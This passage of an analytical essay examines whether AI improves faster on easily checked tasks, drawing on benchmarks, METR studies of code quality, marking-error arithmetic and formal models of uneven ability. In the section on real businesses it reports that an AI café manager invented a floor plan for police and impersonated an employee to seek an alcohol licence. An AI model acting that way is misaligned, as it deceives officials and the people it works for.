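AI did best in the families with the lowest scores, the opposite of what the forecast might suggest. Differences in task length explain only a small part of this pattern. Computing tasks were about four times as long as repair tasks, which would account for about 4 points of the 13-percentage-point gap between them.

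However, the comparison is not a fair test of the forecast. Construction scores low because most of its tasks are physical, but Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical tasks. The remaining construction tasks mostly involve text, such as instructions and reports. Workers in different fields may also have different standards. The models had to answer in writing, without opening files or running code, so on computing tasks they could not use the tests that help them most.

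A better comparison is possible because both studies use O*NET. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have already rated each task for ease of verification. Researchers could match those ratings with the workers' judgments of the same tasks to see whether AI succeeded more often, or improved faster, on tasks rated easier to verify.

### Longer projects and whole businesses

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, uses longer and more specialised tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. Judges compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models won about 40% of these comparisons at launch. Tawil reports that by March 2026, experts preferred GPT-5.4's work or called it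 a tie 83% of the time. According to Wiblin, Claude Fable 5 lost less than 5% of its comparisons, but AI models graded those.

Results are very different on Scale AI's Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that would each take a person several days. In March 2026 the best system, a version of Claude Opus 4.6, did only 4.17% of them as well as a professional.

People judge the work in both tests, so machine checking can't explain the difference between 83% and 4.17%. GDPval's tasks are shorter and more precisely described. A freelance project also has many parts, and one bad part can make the whole result unusable. AA-Briefcase, a newer test based on a month of work in fields such as product management, shows a similar pattern. Wiblin reports that Claude Fable 5 did many specific things well but fully completed only about 3% of the tasks.

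Running a business is harder still, even though the result is easy to measure. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine, and is scored on how much money it has at the end. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, but the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. According to Wiblin, the models don't stop to work out how to win. Some newer models also earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically.

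This simulation meets all of Karpathy's conditions for practice and gives a continuous reward, as Wei recommends, so the final check is unlikely to explain the models' poor results. The models lack quick feedback on each decision, since a bad supplier contract may not reduce profits until much later. It is also unclear whether any developer has trained a model on this kind of game.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put models in charge of two real businesses. An AI manager called Mona runs one of them, a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged the café's electricity and broadband, and it supervises two baristas through a messaging app and usually orders the food on time. It also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, sent the police an invented floor plan with a request for outdoor seating, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. In two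 months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

A similar system called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco, whose balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Luna handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning. Many new cafés and shops lose money, so these losses are hard to interpret without results from human managers in the same premises. But a model can learn little from running a real business, because the bank balance, though as easy to read as a game score, reflects hundreds of decisions, and the model cannot restart the business from opening day to try different ones.

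Wiblin thinks one of the main open questions in forecasting is whether AI is improving faster at clean, well-specified tasks or at messy ones like these. He knows of no test that can settle it, partly because nobody has a common scale for measuring both.

### An accountant's tasks

Most jobs combine tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are hard to check. An accountant, for example, matches payments and also decides whether a company's accounts can be trusted.

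| Task | How someone can check it | When a mistake is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the books to bank statements | The totals agree, and each payment has a match | At once |
| Calculating the tax due | Software repeats the calculation | At once, if the inputs are right |
| Classifying an unusual expense | Another accountant reviews it | Perhaps years later, in a tax audit |
| Estimating how many customers won't pay | Compare the estimate with later payments | Months later |
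| Deciding whether to approve the accounts | Senior colleagues review the evidence | Perhaps never, or when the company fails |

The easy checks in the first two rows can miss errors because they depend on judgements elsewhere in the table. Totals can agree even when somebody has recorded a payment under the wrong heading, and software will correctly calculate the tax on an incorrect income figure.

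Suppose an accountant works 160 hours a month and spends 70% of them, or 112 hours, on easily checked tasks. If AI does those tasks and checking them takes the accountant a tenth of the time, they take about 11 hours. The other 48 hours, spent on judgement, stay the same. The whole job then takes 59 hours, so one accountant can serve 2.7 times as many clients. Even if checking took no time, the figure would rise only to 3.3. Judgement takes up about 80% of the 59 hours, so any further large gain has to come from reducing that time.

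Somebody also has to approve the accounts and accept responsibility if they are wrong. This takes few hours, but the firm can't finish the job without it, so a firm could automate most of its accountants' hours and still need accountants. The number it needs depends on demand. If lower fees doubled the amount of work, the firm in this example would need about three quarters as many accountants as before.

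The jobs most at risk may be those of beginners, who do much of the matching and calculating. Catalini and colleagues worry that if firms stop hiring beginners, they may later have too few experts to check what AI produces, because people learn to judge such work by doing it.

### Employment since 2022

There is some evidence that fewer young people are getting jobs in the occupations where AI can do the most. Tawil cites a November 2025 paper by Stanford researchers, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since ChatGPT appeared. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% but found no widespread job loss.

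Remote work, rather than AI, may be the cause, since many exposed occupations involve work that people can do from home, and employers may be reluctant to train beginners remotely. An analysis by Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings can be true if young people who would have become programmers are finding other work.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not show that verifiability matters, because measures of exposure usually count the tasks that AI can help with, whether or not the results are easy to check. The index of trainable jobs doesn't predict a gap between age groups. It gives everyone in an occupation the same score, and average scores are highest for mid-career workers (42.9, compared with 37.0 at entry level).

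*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to a test. It sorts cognitive occupations by how much of the work is carrying out tasks and how much is evaluating them. Employment grew more slowly in the occupations with more execution in every period since 2012, and this pattern did not change after ChatGPT was released in 2022. The slower growth is therefore not clear evidence that AI is taking over execution and leaving people to check it.

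The study also compared the same occupations across industries. Execution-heavy occupations shrank faster between 2022 and 2025 in sectors where more firms had adopted AI by 2017, but the difference disappeared on a measure of AI use weighted by employment. The data can't separate the effect of AI from that of other software, which firms often adopt at the same time.

Some execution work is hard to check. Writing a legal brief is execution, for example, but it takes a lawyer to judge the result. No published study appears to have sorted occupations by how easy their output is to check and then compared employment, so the forecast remains untested for whole occupations. The verification marks for O*NET tasks would allow such a study, but it would have to compare occupations in which AI is about equally capable. Otherwise, any difference in employment might come from AI's capability rather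 than from how easily employers can check its work.

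## Whether the pattern comes from what gets measured

Most evidence about AI's progress comes from benchmarks. Researchers rerun a benchmark for every new model, so its tasks need to be easy to mark. Progress on checkable tasks therefore has a long record of scores, while progress on other tasks may go unrecorded. AI could seem to improve faster at checkable tasks even if it were improving just as fast at the rest.

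### Which benchmarks people build

Wei cites solved benchmarks as evidence for his law, but he acknowledges that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular. If nearly all benchmarks are easy to check, nearly all solved benchmarks will be too, whether or not easy checking helps AI learn.

Suppose researchers have built 100 benchmarks, 95 of them easy to check, and AI has solved 60% of each kind, or 57 of the easy-to-check benchmarks and three of the others. Then 95% of the solved benchmarks are easy to check, even though ease of checking made no difference to whether AI solved them. A higher success rate on the easy-to-check benchmarks than on the others would be evidence for the law, but five benchmarks of the other kind are too few for a reliable comparison.

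METR's original time horizons have the same limitation, since a program scored even the messiest tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended. Witkin thinks METR should have given more prominence to the messier half of its tasks, on which no model in the 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time. That result also doesn't show how well models do work that only a person can judge.

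Naam describes a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks and compares estimates based on benchmarks with records of real work at two companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times as fast as the skilled programmers METR uses. Even after a tenfold correction, the estimates would be three or four times as long as the companies' figures.

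Ease of checking may not explain the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks often depend on other people and on goals that change. Cost also keeps long tasks out of benchmarks. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

Selection can also make Wei's law look weaker than it is. People like to publicise surprising failures, and the clock and car-wash questions probably attracted attention because models did badly at something so easy to check. A collection of famous failures therefore overstates how often AI is slow to master checkable tasks, while a collection of solved benchmarks understates it.

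### How unreliable marking hides progress

When researchers do test hard-to-check tasks, marking errors make progress look smaller. Suppose an older model succeeds at 40% of tasks and a newer one at 80%, and the marker is right 75% of the time on both good and bad work. If each model makes 100 attempts, the marker passes 45 from the older model (30 of the 40 good ones and 15 of the 60 bad ones) and 65 from the newer one (60 of the 80 good ones and 5 of the 20 bad ones). The true rise of 40 percentage points appears as a rise of 20.

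In general, if *p* is the true success rate and *a* is the share of verdicts that are right, then:

measured success rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

The measured rise is the true rise multiplied by 2a − 1. The table applies this to the same two models.

| Share of verdicts that are right | Older model's measured rate | Newer model's measured rate | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
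| 90% | 42% | 74% | 32 points |
| 75% | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| 60% | 48% | 56% | 8 points |

A smaller rise is also harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 20 tasks per model if the marker were perfect, and about 93 if the marker were right 75% of the time. Because expert marking is expensive, studies that rely on it often have the fewest tasks, even though marking errors increase the number they need.

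Unreliable marking also limits the highest possible score, as it would when judges compare research steps. If mastery means scoring at least 80%, no model will ever seem to master a task graded by the 75% marker.

Random marking errors can't explain scores near zero, because a marker who misjudges a quarter of attempts at random would pass about a quarter of the worthless ones. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so either the designs were poor or the staff had strict standards.

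### Working code that maintainers would reject

Automatic marking can introduce a separate bias by making checkable work look better than it is. In a 2025 study of code that works but is hard to use, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model did not see the tests those programmers had written, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a project could add without substantial extra work.

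Only four of the 15 attempts passed the tests, so the zero is less striking than it looks. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one failed to do the main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time the original work took.

Even this study included only tasks that already had good tests, because METR needed those tests for the comparison. METR notes that these tasks may have been more clearly defined than ordinary programming work.

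In a larger comparison by METR (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and METR didn't tell them who had written each solution.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so their verdicts were inconsistent with the earlier verdicts on those solutions. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose solutions they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. They rejected some solutions for their style, but others because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

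The gap looks even larger when expressed as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, although the problems were too similar in length for precise estimates.

It is less clear whether the maintainers' acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the test scores. Before the correction, the test scores rose 15.5 percentage points a year faster. The correction reduced the difference to 9.6 points, so inconsistent reviewing may account for more than a third of the original difference. The rest could be due to chance. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error.

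The comparison also depends on how one measures growth. METR's figures imply that the average score from the tests was about 58% and rose by about 28 points a year, while the average from the maintainers was about 33% and rose by about 18 points a year. Relative to its average, the maintainers' score rose at least as fast. One critic reanalysed the same data and found that a flat line predicted the acceptance rates slightly better than a rising one. The data cover five models, which are too few to settle the question.

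The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so the study shows that test scores overstated how usable the code was, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't write better code. Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found before it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

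### Fourteen requirements for one experiment

Pass-or-fail marking can hide progress even when every verdict is right. A researcher asked 12 OpenAI models spanning three years to write code reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge, a small neural network that sees only six pixels.

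The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and had each model try three times. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when most succeeded. But the number of requirements models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 could already define the image-reading network, and o1 built a genuine debate in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 made only subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which caused the debaters to cooperate instead of compete.

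Steady progress can produce such a jump. If a model meets each requirement 80% of the time, and the requirements are independent, it will meet all 14 in 4% of attempts. At 90% it will meet them all in 23% of attempts, and at 99% in 87%.

The experiment also shows how a task can look unverifiable because models are so bad at it. The 14 requirements could in principle have been a training rubric, but the 2023 attempts were so poor that they would have received almost the same score, and GRPO provides no training signal when all the scores in a group are equal. Once models could write parts of the experiment correctly, the same list separated better attempts from worse ones.

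This was a single task with three attempts per model, and the person who chose it also wrote the requirements. The task was mostly programming, and the original paper had been public for years, so newer models may have learned more about it in training. The results show that pass-or-fail grading can hide years of progress, but not that models are making similar hidden progress at choosing good research questions, which may not break down into a list of requirements.

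### Reported gains under equal conditions

Researchers can also overstate progress on checkable tasks by testing models under unequal conditions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such testing has inflated many of the gains credited to RLVR.

A trained model may score higher because researchers allow it more attempts than the original, or simply because it leaves fewer questions blank. In a test of factual knowledge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%.

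Memorising test problems can also inflate scores, as the random-reward experiments suggested for one Qwen model. Tu and colleagues found signs that two larger Qwen models had also memorised much of MATH-500, but not the newer 2025 AIME.

Tu and colleagues then retested several published models with the same number of attempts and the same checker. On the 2024 AIME, the scores of two small models fell, Open-RS3's from 46.7% to 30.9% and STILL-3's from 39.3% to 31.5%. DAPO's score rose slightly, from 50.0% to 51.6%. The published score was higher than the retest in eight of the 14 comparisons they list and lower in six. On average, the published scores were about two percentage points higher.

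These results suggest that published scores are unreliable, but not that they are hugely inflated on average. The AIME has 30 questions, so each one is worth more than three percentage points. Tu and colleagues still consider RLVR effective on checkable tasks, but they would treat reported gains in reasoning as provisional until researchers control for these problems.

### How much measurement could explain

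The choice of what to measure could account for all the support Wei draws from solved benchmarks, because he has no hard-to-check benchmarks to compare them with. It can't account for the progress itself. Models went from failing at competition mathematics to proving open conjectures, and whether a proof passes Lean's check doesn't depend on how popular a benchmark is.

Measurement could explain much of why AI appears to improve faster on tasks that are easy to check. If scores rise by 40 points on checkable tasks and by 20 on hard-to-check ones, the true gains could be equal, because a marker who is right 75% of the time can halve the measured gain. In the study of O*NET tasks by Mertens and colleagues, workers marked all the answers, and newer models improved by similar amounts in most kinds of job.

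The gap in current ability is harder to explain this way. Test scores overstate AI's programming ability, which widens the apparent gap, and strict experts may undervalue its research. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed all the engineering and made no substantial progress on the research questions, a difference too large to attribute to random marking errors. Unreliable marking also can't explain why models did so badly at reading clocks, since a program can mark those answers exactly.

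### The same experts for both kinds of task

A fairer study would have the same experts mark both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. Researchers could first collect new tasks in several fields and pair those that take a person about the same time. In programming, they might pair fixing a bug with designing a program that others can easily extend. People who haven't seen any model's results would rate how easy each task is to check.

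Several generations of models would then attempt all the tasks with the same tools and budget. Experts would mark the attempts in random order, mixed with some human work, without knowing who or what had produced them. They would give partial credit for each requirement met and judge whether the work was usable overall. On the checkable tasks, researchers would also run the automatic tests, without showing the experts the results, to see how much the tests inflate the scores.

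At least two experts should mark each attempt, because their disagreements help researchers estimate how often the verdicts are wrong. Experts who agree can both be wrong, so the researchers would also include some work whose quality they already know. They could then correct the measured gains for marking errors before comparing the two kinds of task.

Suppose that, from one model to another, the true success rate rises from 40% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 40% to 60% on hard-to-check ones. With perfect markers, researchers would need about 170 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these gains. With markers who are right 75% of the time, researchers would need about 760 of each kind, or roughly 3,000 attempts across the two models. Collecting two verdicts on each attempt would require about 6,000 verdicts, about a tenth of the number that Mertens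 and colleagues collected, although experts would take much longer to judge a research plan than a short office document.

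## Other explanations compared across the cases

Models misread clocks, and neither difficulty in checking answers nor unreliable marking explains why. Researchers have proposed other influences on what AI masters first, including how much people have written about a task, how hard developers work on it, how long the task takes, how much unwritten knowledge it needs, and whether it needs a body.

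The table compares these factors across the nine cases. Games and robots have separate rows, as do puzzles and clocks, and cyberattacks and biology, because AI did so differently on the two tasks in each pair. The ratings are rough, and already knowing how AI did on a task makes it hard to rate the task fairly.

| Task | Easy to check? | Human text | Developers' effort | Time a person needs | Unwritten context | Physical action | When AI became good |
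|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | yes | some | high | hours | none | no | 2016 |
| Robot chores | yes | little | high | minutes | some | yes | not yet, except single trained jobs |
| Competition mathematics, final answers | yes | much | high | minutes | none | no | 2024–25 |
| Fixing software against tests | yes | much | high | hours | some | no | 2025–26 |
| Research judgement | no | little | unclear | months | much | no | not yet |
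| ARC puzzles | yes | little | low, then high | minutes | none | no | 2024–26 |
| Reading clocks | yes | little | apparently low | seconds | none | no | not clearly yet |
| Translation and conversation, major languages | no | much | low at first | minutes | little | no | 2020–23 |
| Medical answers | only with a rubric | much | rising | minutes | some | no | 2023–26 |
| Cyberattacks | yes | much | high | hours | little | no | 2026 |
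| Laboratory biology | slowly | much | low | weeks | much | yes | not shown |
| Running a small business | slowly | some | unclear | months | much | some | not yet |

By this count, AI has mastered seven of the twelve tasks, including five of the seven that are easy to check and two of the other five. The supply of text fits these results slightly better, since AI has mastered five of the six tasks with a lot of human text and two of the other six. But the two factors would fit equally well if running a business were counted as having a lot of text, as the number of management books might suggest.

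Task length fits the cases best. AI mastered seven of the nine tasks that take a person hours or less, and none of the three that take weeks or months. Language models also became good at translation and competition answers, which take minutes, before software fixes and cyberattacks, which take hours. The exceptions are clocks and robot chores, which are short but still hard for AI.

The three longest tasks also need the most unwritten context, and nobody can check any of them quickly. Twelve tasks are too few to separate the effects of length, unwritten context and ease of checking. Developers' effort is even harder to assess, because outsiders often infer a company's effort from its results, and effort inferred that way will always seem to explain those results.

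### What developers choose to train

Karpathy amended his argument at an investors' event in April 2026. He now explains AI's jagged profile by two factors, whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He thinks many checkable tasks were left out of training because they are worth little money, while code is worth so much that companies build more training environments for it. In a post earlier that month, which Willison (2026) quotes, he said that programming improved both because tests supply a clear reward and because business customers value it, so the largest share of the team works on it.

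Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's coding agent with its voice mode, which got simple questions wrong. Willison points out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. Part of the gap therefore reflects which products OpenAI had updated, regardless of how easy each product's output is to check.

His main example is chess. People noticed that GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and some saw this as general progress. Karpathy attributes it to a large amount of chess data that somebody at OpenAI decided to add to the pretraining. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*, supports part of this explanation. One participant cites an OpenAI paper, according to which GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1,800. According to the discussion, a version of GPT-3.5 released after GPT-4 played at about 1,800, and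 the participant guesses that it had trained on similar games. If so, even a generally weaker model could play well with enough chess data.

Chess results were equally easy to check throughout, so the choice of data explains the chess case better than verifiability does. But the models learned by predicting moves in recorded games rather than by playing for a reward, so the case supports the text explanation as much as Karpathy's.

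Karpathy also describes asking models to simplify microGPT, his single-file program for training and running a small language model. They couldn't do it, although a computer can measure a program's length and test whether a shorter version still works. He suspects that developers have not rewarded simplicity in training. Length is only a crude measure of simplicity, but the example suggests that a usable check does little to improve models until developers train them on it.

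Karpathy had a model write the summary of his talk, and it turns the idea into a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Taken literally, the formula implies that AI will have no special strength at any task nobody can check, because multiplying by zero gives zero. Translation and conversation are counterexamples. The formula may also count one influence twice, since economic value matters mainly by attracting training attention.

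### Missing context and memory

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives ease of checking as one of four reasons AI's abilities may stay uneven. She also asks whether people can give the model everything it needs to know. They can with a software project, because it consists of text. But a colleague of hers who manages research grant finances has to use several awkward websites, work out which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call for an exception. Confirming that a payment went through is presumably easy, so a model's difficulty with this job would come more from missing context than from difficulty in checking the work.

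Her other two reasons are physical work and opponents who try to trick the model. A scientist using AI in research has no such opponents, while a company whose AI deals with the public may have many. Opponents affect where people can rely on a model more than what it can learn.

Ethan Mollick, who helped to coin the term "jagged frontier", puts more weight on memory. In *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he argues that models struggle with many jobs because they don't permanently learn from the work they do. He describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would have taken people about 12 years. The model was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but people still had to deal with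 them.

ARC-AGI-3 supports Mollick's point about memory, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled on the same games once it could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves. But reading a clock requires neither memory of earlier work nor knowledge of an office's customs.

Mollick also expects progress to come in sudden jumps, because companies concentrate on whatever weakness is holding their products back. He calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, and gives mathematics as an example. Another is image generation, which improved enough in late 2025 to produce whole slide presentations, although there is no answer key for judging a picture. If he is right, a task's present difficulty is a poor guide to its future difficulty, because companies may work on a task precisely because AI does it badly.

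### Perception and missing milestones

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers need relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for basic perception. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox. A common explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how hard they are. The paradox fits the robot and clock cases better than verifiability does, since the results in both cases are easy to check.

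In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compare AI and human scores on two tests that a program can mark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the 2025 AIME and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a gap of about three standard deviations. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above average on the AIME and 0.47 above on ARC-AGI-1, reducing the gap to about 1.8. The models were therefore not equally good at two tests that are equally easy to check, but the gap narrowed quickly. Morris and colleagues use these figures to illustrate their method, and two tests are too few to establish a general rule about perception.

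The long-task explanation is that even a clear final result may provide little guidance along the way. Suppose a project has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Only 0.6% of attempts would succeed. If attempts were sampled in groups of eight, every attempt would fail in about 95% of groups, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from those groups. If a program could check each step separately, about 34% of groups of eight attempts at a step would contain both successes and failures.

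Ease of checking may matter less as tasks get longer. A program that takes months to write often has vague goals and no test for whether an early decision was good, so training a model on it may be almost as hard as training it on work that nobody can check. Bun's rewrite went quickly partly because a test suite had already divided it into thousands of small, checkable jobs.

### Three formal accounts

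*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives the mathematics behind Gans's comparison of AI to an unreliable river crossing. A model has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance is in the wide gaps, so the average a person experiences while crossing is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap, but 80% of the distance is still in the wider ones.

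Verification enters his model only when somebody decides whether to use the AI:

benefit of using the AI = 1 − uncertainty / q

A higher *q* means lower stakes or easier verification. In the model, average uncertainty is one sixth of the experienced gap, or about 1.13 here. The benefit is −0.13 when *q* = 1, so the person should refuse, but it rises to +0.43 when *q* = 2. Gans shows how uneven knowledge alone could produce jagged performance, and why people would still adopt AI first where checking is easy. He assumes that the known points fall at random, so the model can't explain why AI's knowledge is denser in some subjects than others.

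In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) treat training as a limited resource. (This is Peng Wei, not the Jason Wei of verifier's law.) For each adjustment to a model, they calculate what share of the effect falls on each skill, and they prove that persistently unequal shares lead to unequal gains. More training on one skill leaves less for the others, unless the skills overlap enough to help each other.

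The proof assumes that a skill's gain stays roughly in proportion to its share, which is already close to the conclusion. The paper is mainly theoretical, but it makes predictions that developers could test. For example, unequal shares early in training should predict a jagged profile later, and adding a training objective for a neglected skill should revive it. This is a formal version of Karpathy's "labs care". Verifiability fits into it too, since a group of attempts that all receive the same reward uses computing time without adjusting the model.

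Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, ran an experiment on networks small enough to examine in detail. Each network received a board with five slots, each with a total, and had to predict what kind of board would come next. The right prediction depended only on the total in slot 1 and what had happened on earlier boards. After training, a simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time.

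A program could have checked all five totals equally well, but the network kept a clear record of only the one its task required. Its average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences it assigned about a quarter of the probability to wrong outcomes. Giving the network the exact totals did not remove every failure. The experiment shows that training can produce uneven ability even when the correct answers are exact. Tsiokos did not test whether this happens in larger systems or compare easily checked tasks with others.

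### Effort that follows the check

Treating effort and verifiability as rivals can be misleading, because developers choose many tasks precisely because a program can check them. Suppose they build training environments for 80% of checkable tasks and 10% of the others. Suppose also that AI masters 75% of the tasks with an environment and 15% of those without one, whether or not they are easy to check. The results would be:

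- checkable tasks: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 15% = 63%
- other tasks: 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 15% = 21%

AI would master checkable tasks three times as often as other tasks. Verifiability matters a great deal in this example, but only because developers put more effort into checkable tasks. A researcher who compared only tasks that had received the same effort would find no difference, and might conclude that verifiability didn't matter. A forecaster could still use it as a guide, at least until developers changed how they choose tasks.

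A task's value can also affect how easy it is to check. When a task is valuable enough, developers pay people to write answer keys, medical rubrics or marking schemes for proofs. Money can therefore increase both effort and ease of checking, and the two will then rise together even if only one of them improves the model.

### Comparisons that hold something fixed

A few comparisons hold some of these factors roughly constant. Models translate less well into languages with little available text, though a bilingual person can check the results just as easily. This supports the supply of text, rather than ease of checking, as the explanation. It doesn't separate the effect of text from that of developers' effort, because a company that decides to support a language usually collects more text in it, as Tencent did when it added languages between Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3.

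Scores on the ARC puzzles rose quickly once developers worked on them, even though the check stayed the same, which shows that effort matters. But Karpathy's amended claim depends on effort working as quickly without a check, and the puzzles don't show that. He advises start-ups to look for valuable, checkable tasks that the large developers have neglected. If start-ups progressed quickly on those tasks and much more slowly on neglected tasks that are hard to check, despite similar spending, that would be good evidence that checking itself matters.

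Comparing mathematical answers with proofs comes closest to isolating the effect of easier checking. Both belong to the same subject, people have written a great deal of both, and neither needs physical work or knowledge of a particular office. AI reached a high standard on proofs at most ten months after it did on answers, and part of that delay came from harder problems. But the two didn't receive equal effort. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they were hard to check, which is how verifiability would be expected to influence effort. The total effect of easier checking in this case, including the effort it attracted, was probably a matter of months.

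### A claim that could fit every result

The claim about verifiability may be impossible to refute. A defender can stretch "verifiable" to cover any task AI has mastered, and can say that any task it fails was harder to check than it looked. Karpathy's amendment makes the claim even harder to refute, because a defender can also attribute wrong predictions to training attention or data coverage. He also says that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggests a council of model judges for writing.

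That remark is reasonable as advice to developers, since it turns a yes-or-no question into one about how much effort a good check would take. But if every task is verifiable to some extent, verifiability can't predict the order in which AI masters tasks unless somebody measures it beforehand. The phrase "labs care" in the amended claim has the same problem. A company's published plans and spending could be evidence of how much it cares about a task, but a high score on that task can't be, because the score is what the claim has to predict.

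### Scoring tasks before the results are known

Wei's five properties could provide such a measure. People who know a task well but haven't seen how AI performs on it could give the task up to two points for each property. The limits below are arbitrary, but anyone could apply them the same way.

| Property | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: how often two experts agree | under 80% | 80–95% | over 95% |
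| Speed: time for one verdict | over a day | a minute to a day | under a minute |
| Scale: verdicts per day for $1,000 | under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |
| Low noise: share of verdicts that are wrong | over 10% | 1–10% | under 1% |
| Continuous reward: how finely the check ranks answers | pass or fail | a few grades | a fine scale |

The score should describe the easiest check that existed on the day of scoring. Reading a clock would get 10 points. A competition answer with a key would get 8, because the key shows only whether the answer is right or wrong. A written olympiad proof marked by human experts in early 2025 might get 5. A translation marked by bilingual people might get 3, and the choice of a research question might get 1.

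These scores correctly put answers before proofs, and research questions after answers, proofs and translation. But they wrongly put clocks before answers, proofs and translation, and both kinds of mathematics before translation. If we leave out the pair of clocks and research questions, neither of which AI has clearly mastered, the scores order four of the nine remaining pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. This isn't a fair estimate of their general accuracy, because clocks and translation are well-known exceptions, but it does show that the claim can fail once the scores are fixed.

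To test this fairly, researchers could draw tasks at random from a list such as O*NET, publish each task's score for ease of verification, and wait two years. They would exclude tasks that AI had already mastered, because including them would count past results as successful predictions. They would also keep the original scores even if developers built a better check in the meantime. If AI had by then mastered 50% of the high-scoring tasks and 30% of the low-scoring ones, researchers would need about 93 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

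Researchers should also record how long each task takes a person, how much people have published about it, how much unwritten context it needs, and what employers pay for it. Pay is an imperfect sign of which tasks developers will work on, but outsiders can measure it before any results exist. The study could then test whether verifiability improves a forecast that already uses the other factors. If it doesn't, forecasters could leave verifiability out, even if developers still need a way to check answers to train their models.
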